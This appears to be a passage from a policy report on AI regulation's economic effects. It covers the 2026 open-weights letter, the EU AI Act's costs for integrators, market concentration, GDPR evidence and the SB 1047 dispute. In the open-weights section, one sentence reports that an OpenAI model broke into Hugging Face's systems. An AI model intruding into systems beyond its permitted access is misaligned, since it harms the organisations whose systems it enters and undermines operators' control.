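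Managed access could fill part of this gap. NTI's framework, described earlier, would match checks on users to the risk of each biological tool. An academic developer would have to run a service and review applications instead of uploading a file, and few research grants pay for that. If the Act does not cover the model, the lab has no open-source exemption to lose by restricting access. A lab with a general-purpose model can check users' identities before they download the weights, but it loses the exemption if it keeps the weights private.

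### The July 2026 letter on open weights

Far more university labs use open-weight models than train large ones, so restrictions on companies' releases could affect universities more than the duties universities face themselves. Such restrictions became a public dispute in summer 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, and lawmakers had proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models.

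On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed after a few days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

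The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task, and let outside researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

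Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) points out that it could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* links Microsoft's support to its cloud business. Universities appear in the letter as beneficiaries, but none signed it.

University labs still have reason to want open weights. A lab with its own copy of a model can study its internal workings, fine-tune it without permission and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A company can retire a closed model or route some questions to a weaker one. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself because closed models restricted such security work.

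### Replies to the letter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He is concerned about dangerous ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use or enforce safeguards, and can't withdraw them. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might quickly use a model's help to make a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

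Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei points to industry proposals that would require this while exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect most academic developers, but only because their models are weak. A university that trained a very capable model would have to pay for the tests. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that Anthropic's preferred measures favour companies that already own the computing power.

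The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also spare most universities. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and spending on AI, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill's opponents worry that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Thezvi replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model.

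Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) takes a position between the two. Before releasing its open model Inkling, the company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities, had four outside organisations test the model, and fine-tuned it to see how harmful it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

That comparison suits universities well. If a lab's model is weaker than several that anyone can already download, releasing it gives an attacker little new, and modest tests may be enough to show this. The lab should still check whether its model makes a dangerous ability easier to use, as Thinking Machines Lab did. A specialised biological model may have no similar open model to be compared with, so the lab would need more evidence.

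For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a staged release, starting with monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The developer would publish the weights only when the evidence supported doing so. Researchers could do useful work during the early stages, but those who need to examine the weights directly would have to wait or get special access.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against spending political effort on a ban on open weights now. It puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier, which would give society some warning, and predicts that governments will act after the first serious harm. It acknowledges that progress in biology might be too fast for this. A ban passed after an attack would also not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

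The fact that a release cannot be undone is therefore a good reason to test the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights, but not to burden the typical university release, which adds little to what is already available. If those tests delay or stop the strongest open releases, universities will lose some of the models they would have built on, even though they have no duties themselves. Public funding for the tests would shorten the delay, and giving researchers early access to the weights on secure university computers would reduce their losses in the meantime.

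## Costs passed on to companies that build on models

An integrator such as the hospital supplier has no duties under the AI Act's model rules, but it can still be worse off when the model it uses is designated. The provider may charge more, shift more of the risk to its customers, release the model late in Europe or withdraw it. The integrator also has to check any documents the provider sends. Those documents can also save it work, which is why some small-business groups wanted strict rules for the largest providers.

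### What builders report

For their white paper *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked companies and civil society organisations about the Act. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The companies ranged from small firms to large corporations in fields such as banking, health care and manufacturing.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that companies struggle more with the AI Act's overlap with other EU laws than with the Act itself. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with existing risk-management rules for banks. Makers of medical software must provide clinical evidence before they get the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity), but the AI Act suggests that the mark should come before the clinical evaluation. Resolving this conflict could easily cost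 the hospital supplier more than anything its model provider passes on.

Small firms feel these costs most. The chief executive of Zana Technologies said a start-up making a high-risk device has to employ a regulatory officer from the first day. Some participants also said customers increasingly choose large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply.

This commissioned policy paper can't show how common each problem is, because its sample is small and Hacker and colleagues chose it for variety. The interviews took place within three months of the model rules taking effect, long before the Commission could enforce them. Most of the complaints concern rules on uses of AI, so they provide little evidence of what designating a model costs.

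### Prices and the ability to switch

If a designation adds a cost to every request a model handles, the provider and the integrator split that cost as they would the sales tax described earlier. The integrator bears most of it unless it can easily switch to a similar model, in which case it bears little. How much of its share the integrator can pass on to its own customer, the hospital, depends in turn on how easily the hospital can switch to a similar product.

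How much of a cost providers pass on also depends on whether their rivals have the same cost. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes costs common to all suppliers from those that only one supplier has. If every provider in the upper tier runs the same safety filter, all their prices rise, and the integrator can avoid the increase only by choosing a model from the lower tier.

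Large providers can recover a fixed cost from customers more easily than small ones, which are more likely to bear it themselves. The Future Society's dated estimate for a model at the systemic-risk threshold was €981,000. A provider with €50 million in annual sales could recover that by raising prices about 2% for a year. One with €5 million would need to raise them about 20% and would probably lose customers.

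*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economic research showing that suppliers gain market power over customers who would find it costly to leave. They may offer low prices at first and raise them later. As a rough guide,

largest yearly increase a customer will accept = S / T

where S is the one-off cost of switching and T is the number of years the customer still expects to use the model. If retesting the hospital tool with another model would cost €60,000 and the supplier plans to sell the tool for three more years, its provider could charge up to €20,000 a year more. A firm with a simple marketing chatbot has much less to retest and can leave sooner.

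Open-source models give some builders an alternative. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a 2025 survey by McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Of the technology decision-makers surveyed, 60% reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, while 48% preferred proprietary tools because they get results sooner. These answers don't measure the cost of moving an existing product to an open-source model.

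How much of a price increase an integrator can pass on to consumers also depends on its competitors. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models two competing firms that buy fine-tuning and inference (the running of the model) from the same provider. Each firm pays for an inference request whenever a consumer uses its product. If the price per request rises for both, neither gains an advantage, so they can pass on more of the increase than a firm whose rival uses a cheaper model.

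It is hard to tell from actual prices whether compliance costs are passed on. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models became about two-thirds cheaper between April and November 2026. Compliance costs may have slowed that fall, but cheaper computing and competition could hide the effect. A better test would be to compare the prices of designated and undesignated models of similar ability before and after enforcement began.

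### Contract terms

A provider can also shift more liability to its customers without changing its prices. Participants in the white paper said that model providers tend to distance themselves from liability once someone has modified the model, even though the modifier often lacks the technical information it needs. They were describing fine-tuning in general, so their testimony doesn't show whether designation makes providers' liability terms stricter.

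Providers have some reason to be cautious. Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, said a provider can't supply all the information a customer needs without knowing how the customer will use the model, which it called a "chicken-and-egg problem."

If a product has a 1% chance each year of causing a €500,000 claim, the average cost is €5,000 a year. A large provider could treat this as routine, but a single claim could bankrupt a ten-person integrator. The integrator may have to buy insurance or turn down medical customers. After the political agreement on the EU AI Act in December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, welcomed the prospect of model contract clauses to balance larger companies' power. But an integrator benefits only if its provider accepts the clauses.

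### Late releases and sudden withdrawals

The evidence on delays is better. GovAI, a British research centre, examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026, according to the Croatian tportal news report *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. At least 11% of releases by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came late to the EU or not at all, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases.

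The regulation involved was mostly data protection law, as the headline of Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) indicates. Any effect of the AI Act may appear only in the coming years, so the study is not evidence that designation delays models. Some of the delays may also not have affected integrators, who normally use an API. For example, the delay of 71 days for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the EU was for its web app.

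The United Kingdom is still a useful comparison because its data protection law is similar to the EU's. GovAI's researchers attribute the EU's longer list of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The AI Office could prevent some delays by answering providers' questions quickly, without changing any duty.

The clearest case of a sudden withdrawal is Anthropic's Fable 5, which was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks in June 2026 after the US export-control order. Any firm whose product depended on it had to switch models or suspend the product. The AI Act could also lead to sudden withdrawals, because the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model since August, as Stan reports.

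An integrator can prepare for a model's withdrawal by testing its product on a second model and keeping that version up to date. This adds to its testing costs even if the first model stays available, but it also makes switching cheaper, which helps the integrator resist a price increase.

### Models that exclude the EU

An integrator can become responsible for a model it has not changed. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish three situations:

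| How the integrator gets the model | Who counts as the model's provider |
|---|---|
| The developer first supplies it in the EU | The developer |
| The developer first supplies it outside the EU and has not clearly excluded the EU | The developer, once the finished product reaches the EU |
| The developer first supplies it outside the EU and has clearly excluded the EU | The integrator |

Suppose an American developer's licence bans the use of a systemic-risk model in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. A hospital supplier gets the model through a US subsidiary, builds its tool and sells it to a hospital in Paris. The Commission would treat the supplier as the model's provider. The supplier would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its own changes,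 but they don't limit the duties of such an integrator in the same way.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version added the case of a model first supplied outside the EU. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to meet the rules, even if its developer disclaims the European market and the model arrives there inside other companies' products.

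With one clause, the developer can shift the whole legal burden to an integrator that may have no way to meet the duties. The developer has more reason to do this if its model is in the upper tier. Most integrators would then choose another model, so their usual loss would be access to the developer's model.

The exclusion of Europe has to be "clear and unequivocal", so the developer remains responsible if its licence doesn't mention Europe. An integrator can protect itself by checking the licence before building and keeping a copy of the version it accepted.

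### How duties on providers can help builders

During the negotiations on the Act, Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, should regulate themselves. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance objected in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that large providers would then shift responsibility for compliance to their customers, especially small firms. DW reports that the group claims to represent more than 45,000 enterprises.

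An earlier statement by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, explains that a small firm using a model through an API can't see the training data or check how the developer managed risks. If the law required the firm to vouch for the data and the risk management, the firm would depend on the developer's good faith. The Mozilla Foundation similarly argued that rules for developers would spare small integrators from having to fix flaws built into the models.

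The final law gives integrators a right to information that few could obtain by bargaining. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to explain a model's capabilities and limitations well enough for integrators to meet their own duties. The minimum contents, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's acceptable-use policy
- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
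- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

Providers must offer this information without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Those that follow the Code of Practice must also answer requests for further information within 14 days, as the law firm Kennedys explains.

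Sharing documents with integrators can save far more than it costs. If a provider spends €30,000 on documents that save each of 1,000 integrators a day's work worth €400, the integrators save €400,000 in total.

The right is limited because providers can protect trade secrets and the minimum list does not include test results. Integrators also have to turn the information into their own documents. Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that producing and updating "20 or 50 required documents" was far worse than registering a system would be.

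Designation adds little to downstream companies' right to information about closed models, because providers in both tiers have to supply it. It matters more for open-source models, whose providers are exempt only in the lower tier. A small legal-technology firm said in the white paper that it had no real insight into how such models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. If an open-source model enters the upper tier, its developer has to write the documents and provide them to firms like this one.

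DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents the digital industry, warned lawmakers against regulating Europe's new model developers "out of existence". It also cited a compliance cost of well over €300,000 for a 50-person company bringing one AI product to market. But that cost comes from the rules for products, so the figure also supports requiring model providers to do more of the compliance work.

The DIGITAL SME Alliance made it a condition that the rules for models spare start-ups and medium-sized firms. In December 2023 it welcomed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP because only three companies, all American, were likely to exceed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed twelve developers above the threshold. Integrators still benefit from model providers' duty to inform them, but the Alliance's assumption that only very large companies would bear the costs of the upper tier no longer holds.

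### Bargaining between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model how the developer of a general-purpose model shares revenue with a specialist that adapts it to one field. The two first agree on a split. The developer then improves the model, and the specialist improves it further:

developer's payoff = δ × revenue − developer's cost

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × revenue − specialist's cost

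δ is the developer's share. The model assumes that a better product earns more, that both sides know each other's costs, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the main examples, each further improvement also costs more than the last.

The specialist has bargaining power because it can walk away. Even a developer that could dictate the split might leave the specialist some revenue, because a specialist that earns nothing has no reason to improve the product. If costs rise with the square of the improvement and the specialist's costs are half the developer's, the developer does best by taking two-thirds of the revenue. If extra testing raises the specialist's costs to 80% of the developer's, that share rises to 83%. A rule that makes the specialist's work more expensive can also reduce its share of the revenue. If its costs rise too far, the specialist won't enter the market,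 and its field gets no product.

The model has only one developer, so the specialist can't switch. The specialist could refuse a poor split if it had a rival developer to fall back on.

### Safety rules that fall on one side

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the same researchers, adds a regulator that sets minimum safety levels. The simplest version assumes that revenue depends only on the finished product's safety, that the specialist can't make the model less safe, and that nobody breaks the rules. The table shows the paper's example, in which both sides have the same costs and choose the split that gives the largest joint payoff. The specialist's payoffs and the last row's figures follow from the paper's formulas, and the last row assumes an equal split.

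| Minimum safety level | Developer's share | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 88% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer has to leave the specialist enough revenue to make safety work worthwhile. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can do slightly less safety work itself and take most of the revenue. The specialist still complies because it breaks even. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the specialist loses its entire profit.

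Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will reduce safety whenever both sides receive part of the revenue. Only a rule that requires less safety than the two would have provided anyway can do this. Suitable rules for both sides can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

Once the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk products apply, both the provider of a systemic-risk model and the company building a high-risk product on it will have safety duties. If the model is in the lower tier, the company building the product will carry most of the burden. Raising the systemic-risk threshold would mean that more high-risk products are built on lower-tier models. Safety would suffer only if the legal standard were lower than what customers already demand.

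The result also depends on customers paying for safety. This is realistic for a radiology tool, because hospitals want accurate results. It is less realistic for the dangers the upper tier is meant to address, because a hospital has little reason to pay more for a model that makes it harder for strangers to build a weapon.

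## Effects on market concentration

Critics often argue that designating models strengthens the largest AI companies, because most compliance work is a fixed cost that stays about the same however much a firm sells. A higher fixed cost raises the sales a firm needs to survive, so fewer firms enter and the survivors hold larger shares of the market. The size of this effect depends on how large the cost is and which firms have to pay it.

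### A simple model of entry

In a standard textbook model, identical firms sell the same product, and new ones enter as long as they can cover their fixed costs. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and every unit costs the same to produce, each firm earns K / (n + 1)² before fixed costs. Here n is the number of firms and K depends on the size of the market and the cost per unit. Entry stops when these earnings only just cover the fixed cost F:

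K / (n + 1)² = F, so n + 1 = √(K / F)

The number of firms plus one is therefore proportional to 1/√F, where F is now the total fixed cost of entry, including chips, salaries and compliance.

The Future Society's dated estimate of the compliance cost at the systemic-risk threshold was €981,000. For developers that each invest €234 million, this raises the fixed cost F by 0.4%. In a market with ten such firms, the number of firms n falls from 10 to 9.98. For companies that each spend €6 million on modifying a systemic-risk model, the same compliance cost raises F by 16%, and n falls from 10 to 9.2. Since the number of firms must be whole, one of the ten leaves, and the gap between price and unit cost grows by about 10%.

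That result assumes all ten firms were only just breaking even. If an eleventh firm would almost have broken even by entering, F could rise by up to 19% before any firm left.

The model also treats newcomers and established firms alike. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) separates the two in its framework for the app market. Suppose an established developer has already spent €20 million on an AI model that will bring in another €2 million. It will pay €981,000 to keep selling it. A newcomer that would have to spend €20 million to earn €20.5 million would enter only if it didn't have to pay the €981,000. A rule can therefore discourage entry even if no existing firm leaves.

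### A barrier to growth

A compute threshold exempts most small firms from compliance costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that these costs would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, and that the rules would apply only to the largest companies. It assumes that training runs will eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars and that the threshold will rise over time. But the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, which well-funded startups can already reach.

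If only the market leaders are above the threshold, the rule may even reduce concentration, because it raises their costs but not their smaller rivals'. But a rival loses this advantage when it develops its first model above 10^25 FLOP. It must then take on the risk framework, the tests and the security duties all at once, just as it begins to challenge the leaders.

For most would-be challengers, other barriers are much higher than compliance costs. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, notes that frontier training needs specialised hardware, energy and capital that many smaller organisations lack. At the rental price of $4 per chip-hour used earlier, a run the size of Grok-3's would cost about $510 million. A startup that can't raise this couldn't afford the run even without a compliance bill of one or two million dollars. The Future Society also assumed a yearly payroll about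 42 times its compliance estimate at the threshold.

However, compute gets cheaper every year, while specialists' time does not. At the illustrative price, the €981,000 compliance bill is about a tenth of the cost of compute for a model at the EU threshold. If the rental price of compute fell by three-quarters, the bill would be nearly 40% of that cost. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, compliance will become a larger share of a small developer's cost of crossing it.

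### Staying below a threshold

Some firms may decide to stay below the designation threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where employers with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that many reported 49 employees and far fewer reported 50.

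Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model with flexible wages, large firms' profits fall by more than 1%. Small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because weaker demand for workers lowers wages and the extra duties don't apply to them. On these estimates, the French threshold reduced concentration by shifting business towards small firms. The economy lost output because some of its most productive firms stayed too small.

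Much of the cluster at 49 employees may be due to under-reporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated the size of each firm from payroll records, and the cluster disappeared. At the threshold, the share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had on their payroll jumped from about 50% to 70%. Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid setting up a works council, since the share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49. The related working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, suggests that the threshold's real effects may be limited.

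AI developers, including startups, could avoid a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by stopping training just short of it, or by training past it and declaring a lower figure within the permitted margin of error.

If developers stop training early to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the threshold is holding back their models, which is a reason to make duties increase more gradually. If they under-report their compute, the remedy is to check their figures, for example against cloud invoices, much as Askenazy and colleagues used payroll records. Outside estimates are probably too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below the threshold, since Epoch AI could not tell on which side of it 22 models fell.

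### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

The EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how it affected companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. A week after enforcement began, the average site used about 12.5 suppliers, down from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the enforcement date.

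Johnson and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated with shares in per cent, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. If one firm has half the market and eleven others share the rest equally, the index is about 2,700, so a simple count of firms can greatly understate concentration. The study defines a supplier's share as the percentage of all links between sites and suppliers that involve that supplier.

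| Market | HHI before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall rise in concentration. Without them, it fell by 6.2% in the first week. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

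This differs from the fixed-cost argument because websites chose to use fewer suppliers, so a small supplier could lose customers even if it had paid for full compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have preferred large suppliers because these offered better products or seemed less of a legal risk.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back near its old level. The effect of such a law may be short-lived, but regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may instead have gone back to their old suppliers because breaking the rules seemed safe. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and other changes in a fast-moving industry could have affected the later figures, so they put more weight on those from the first week.

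### Apps that left or never appeared

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that about a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new entry fell by 47%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

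Many of the missing apps would probably have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently can't predict well which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages projects that look unpromising also prevents some successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate a 32% long-run loss in consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay.

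Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store around the time the GDPR took effect. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect, while Apple's store had no comparable drop. The study therefore probably overstates how many apps left because of the law.

Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in entry because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also halved on Apple's store. However, they note that the law covers any developer with European users, so it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. A worldwide slowdown in app development could explain part of the fall.

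### What privacy law can predict about AI

The GDPR applies to solo developers as well as to Google, while the AI Act's upper tier applies only to providers of the largest models and the few developers who heavily modify them. It would therefore be wrong to expect a 47% fall in the number of AI startups. The GDPR also reduced app developers' revenue by limiting targeted advertising, whereas having to test a model costs money but doesn't stop the provider from selling it.

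The app study is more relevant to rules that apply to firms of every size, such as those for high-risk uses. In TechRound's *Experts Comment*, founders and advisers complain that a three-person startup with a CV-screening tool has the same duties as a company with 10,000 staff. They add that large companies can use the legal teams they built for the GDPR. Like small startups, a provider new to the upper tier lacks this advantage.

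Johnson and colleagues' result is more relevant to designation, because it depends on customers' choices rather than on who has the duties. Participants in Hacker and colleagues' white paper said customers already prefer large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply. A hospital might choose a famous provider over an unknown one in the same tier for this reason. The effect of designation itself on that choice is less clear. Some customers may trust a model more if its provider has to test it, while others may worry that the Commission could withdraw it.

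### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, proposed by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, set off the most public argument about whether capability-based rules harm small firms. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety protocol before training, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. Unlike the EU's threshold, the bill's combined computation with cost.

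The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early, broader definition of "hazardous capability" that included dangers that appeared only after other people had fine-tuned the model. Developers could not easily know in advance what that would cover.

Startups and their investors campaigned hard against the bill. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator, signed by more than 140 companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website with a form letter for voters, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter warning that the safety guidance and regulatory fees could discourage people from founding startups. Fortune (2024) reported the broader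 fear that the bill would leave control of AI with a few rich companies.

Founders also worried about liability. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a critic asks how a developer could know what a judge and jury would consider a foreseeable risk ten years later. Wiener replied that the bill covered only the biggest companies with the most powerful models.

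The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the case for academics and small developers in an August 2024 opinion piece for *Fortune*. She argued that developers can't predict every use of their models, that a mandatory "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on open models, and that students and researchers would lose access to them. Li also had a business interest, since her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

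The sponsors amended the bill during this dispute. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener pointed to two changes that reflected open-source developers' concerns: a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and a limit on key duties to models "controlled by the developer". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a version with both changes, so readers can check the main fears against the text.

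| Fear | What the amended text said | Would it have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Small startups would have to test and audit their models | It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train | Only to startups with very large training budgets |
| Ordinary fine-tuners would become regulated developers | They needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Almost never |
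| Developers could delete open models that others had downloaded | The shutdown duty covered only models and copies the developer controlled | No |
| Developers would be responsible for other people's misuse | They had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly grave harm, including from modified copies | Partly, but only to developers of covered models |
| A regulator could later extend the rules to small firms | From 2027 an agency could change the compute figures, but the dollar minimums would stay and rise with inflation | Unlikely |
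| Universities would have to comply | The same high thresholds applied to them | Not at their budgets in 2024 |

Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but was concerned that universities would cross it if governments gave them much more computing power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that she had not made clear how few models the bill covered, and that the shutdown duty did not apply to an open model once it left its developer's control.

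The dollar minimum also meant that the amount of computing needed for coverage would rise as prices fell. At the illustrative price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, so the two tests nearly coincide. If the price halved, the same run would cost $55 million and fall outside the bill. A developer would then need about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The EU's threshold is a fixed number of operations, so it covers less expensive runs as computing prices fall.

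Some objections still applied after the amendments. A startup that raised enough money for a $100 million training run would have needed an outside audit every year from 2026. No case law explained what "reasonable care" meant for AI. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley still expected a significant burden. He said Google could set up a monitoring system much more easily than a startup could, and that developers of open models can hardly track the changes others make to them.

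Universities and small firms could also have lost out indirectly. If a large company had stopped publishing its most capable weights for fear of liability for modified copies, they would have had fewer capable models to build on. The amended text reduced this risk by excluding harm that the model had not materially contributed to, but didn't remove it.

Not all startups opposed the bill. Shortly before the legislature's vote, Fortune (2024) listed several AI startups and a co-founder of the software company Notion among the bill's supporters.

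Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it too broad. Fortune (2024) reports that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings. Such a bill might have been worse for many startups, because it could cover a three-person company with a medical or recruitment tool, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

Newsom then asked Li and two other academic leaders to help develop guardrails for AI. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommends more transparency, partly because it can help competition. It also recommends thresholds that policymakers can replace as well as update. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, also focuses on transparency.

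### Do leading developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Some opponents of SB 1047 saw it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies influence a rule to serve their own interests. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes one group that called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies. The theory is reasonable in principle, because a law that requires safety tests adds little cost for a large developer that already runs them and much more for a new rival.

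Large AI companies' behaviour in 2024 mostly doesn't fit the idea that they seek regulation to burden their rivals. The Markup (2024) describes large technology companies as vocal opponents of SB 1047. OpenAI, then the best-known developer of the models in question, opposed the bill too. In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener remarks that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision and that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do such safety tests anyway. If OpenAI had wanted to burden its rivals, it should have welcomed a law requiring tests it had already promised to do.

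Anthropic's position in 2026 fits the theory better. It wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models and was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the open-weights letter. Such tests would most burden developers of capable open models, and those models compete with Anthropic's. But a company that sincerely feared the misuse of open models would also want such tests, and the proposals Anthropic supports would exempt most startups.

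Lawmakers can learn more from who would bear the costs of a proposed rule than from companies' motives, which are hard to prove and don't determine whether the rule is good. For example, the Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe" models favours companies with several models of their own, whether or not any of them asked for it.

### The AI market in 2025 and 2026

The market has become more open by one crude measure. Twelve developers had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had expected only three. However, the EU's duties for these models began only in August 2025, so the increase is not evidence of their effect either way. It also doesn't show how customers divide their spending among the twelve, which the HHI would measure.

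Some newer firms have since become significant developers. Cursor released its Composer models and Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in 2026. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so investors evidently did not expect the rules to ruin it. All three are well funded, so their success is weak evidence that a ten-person company could do the same.

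Cursor also entered unusually cheaply, by building on Moonshot's open-weight model. In the entry model, open weights lower the entry cost F because a newcomer can skip part of the training cost. Restrictions on the most capable open models could therefore affect entry more than the paperwork for designated models does.

GovAI's data, described earlier, suggest that data protection law is the main reason for late and withheld EU launches. The effect of such delays on concentration is unclear, because while a delay lasts, European customers have fewer models to choose from but European developers have fewer foreign competitors.

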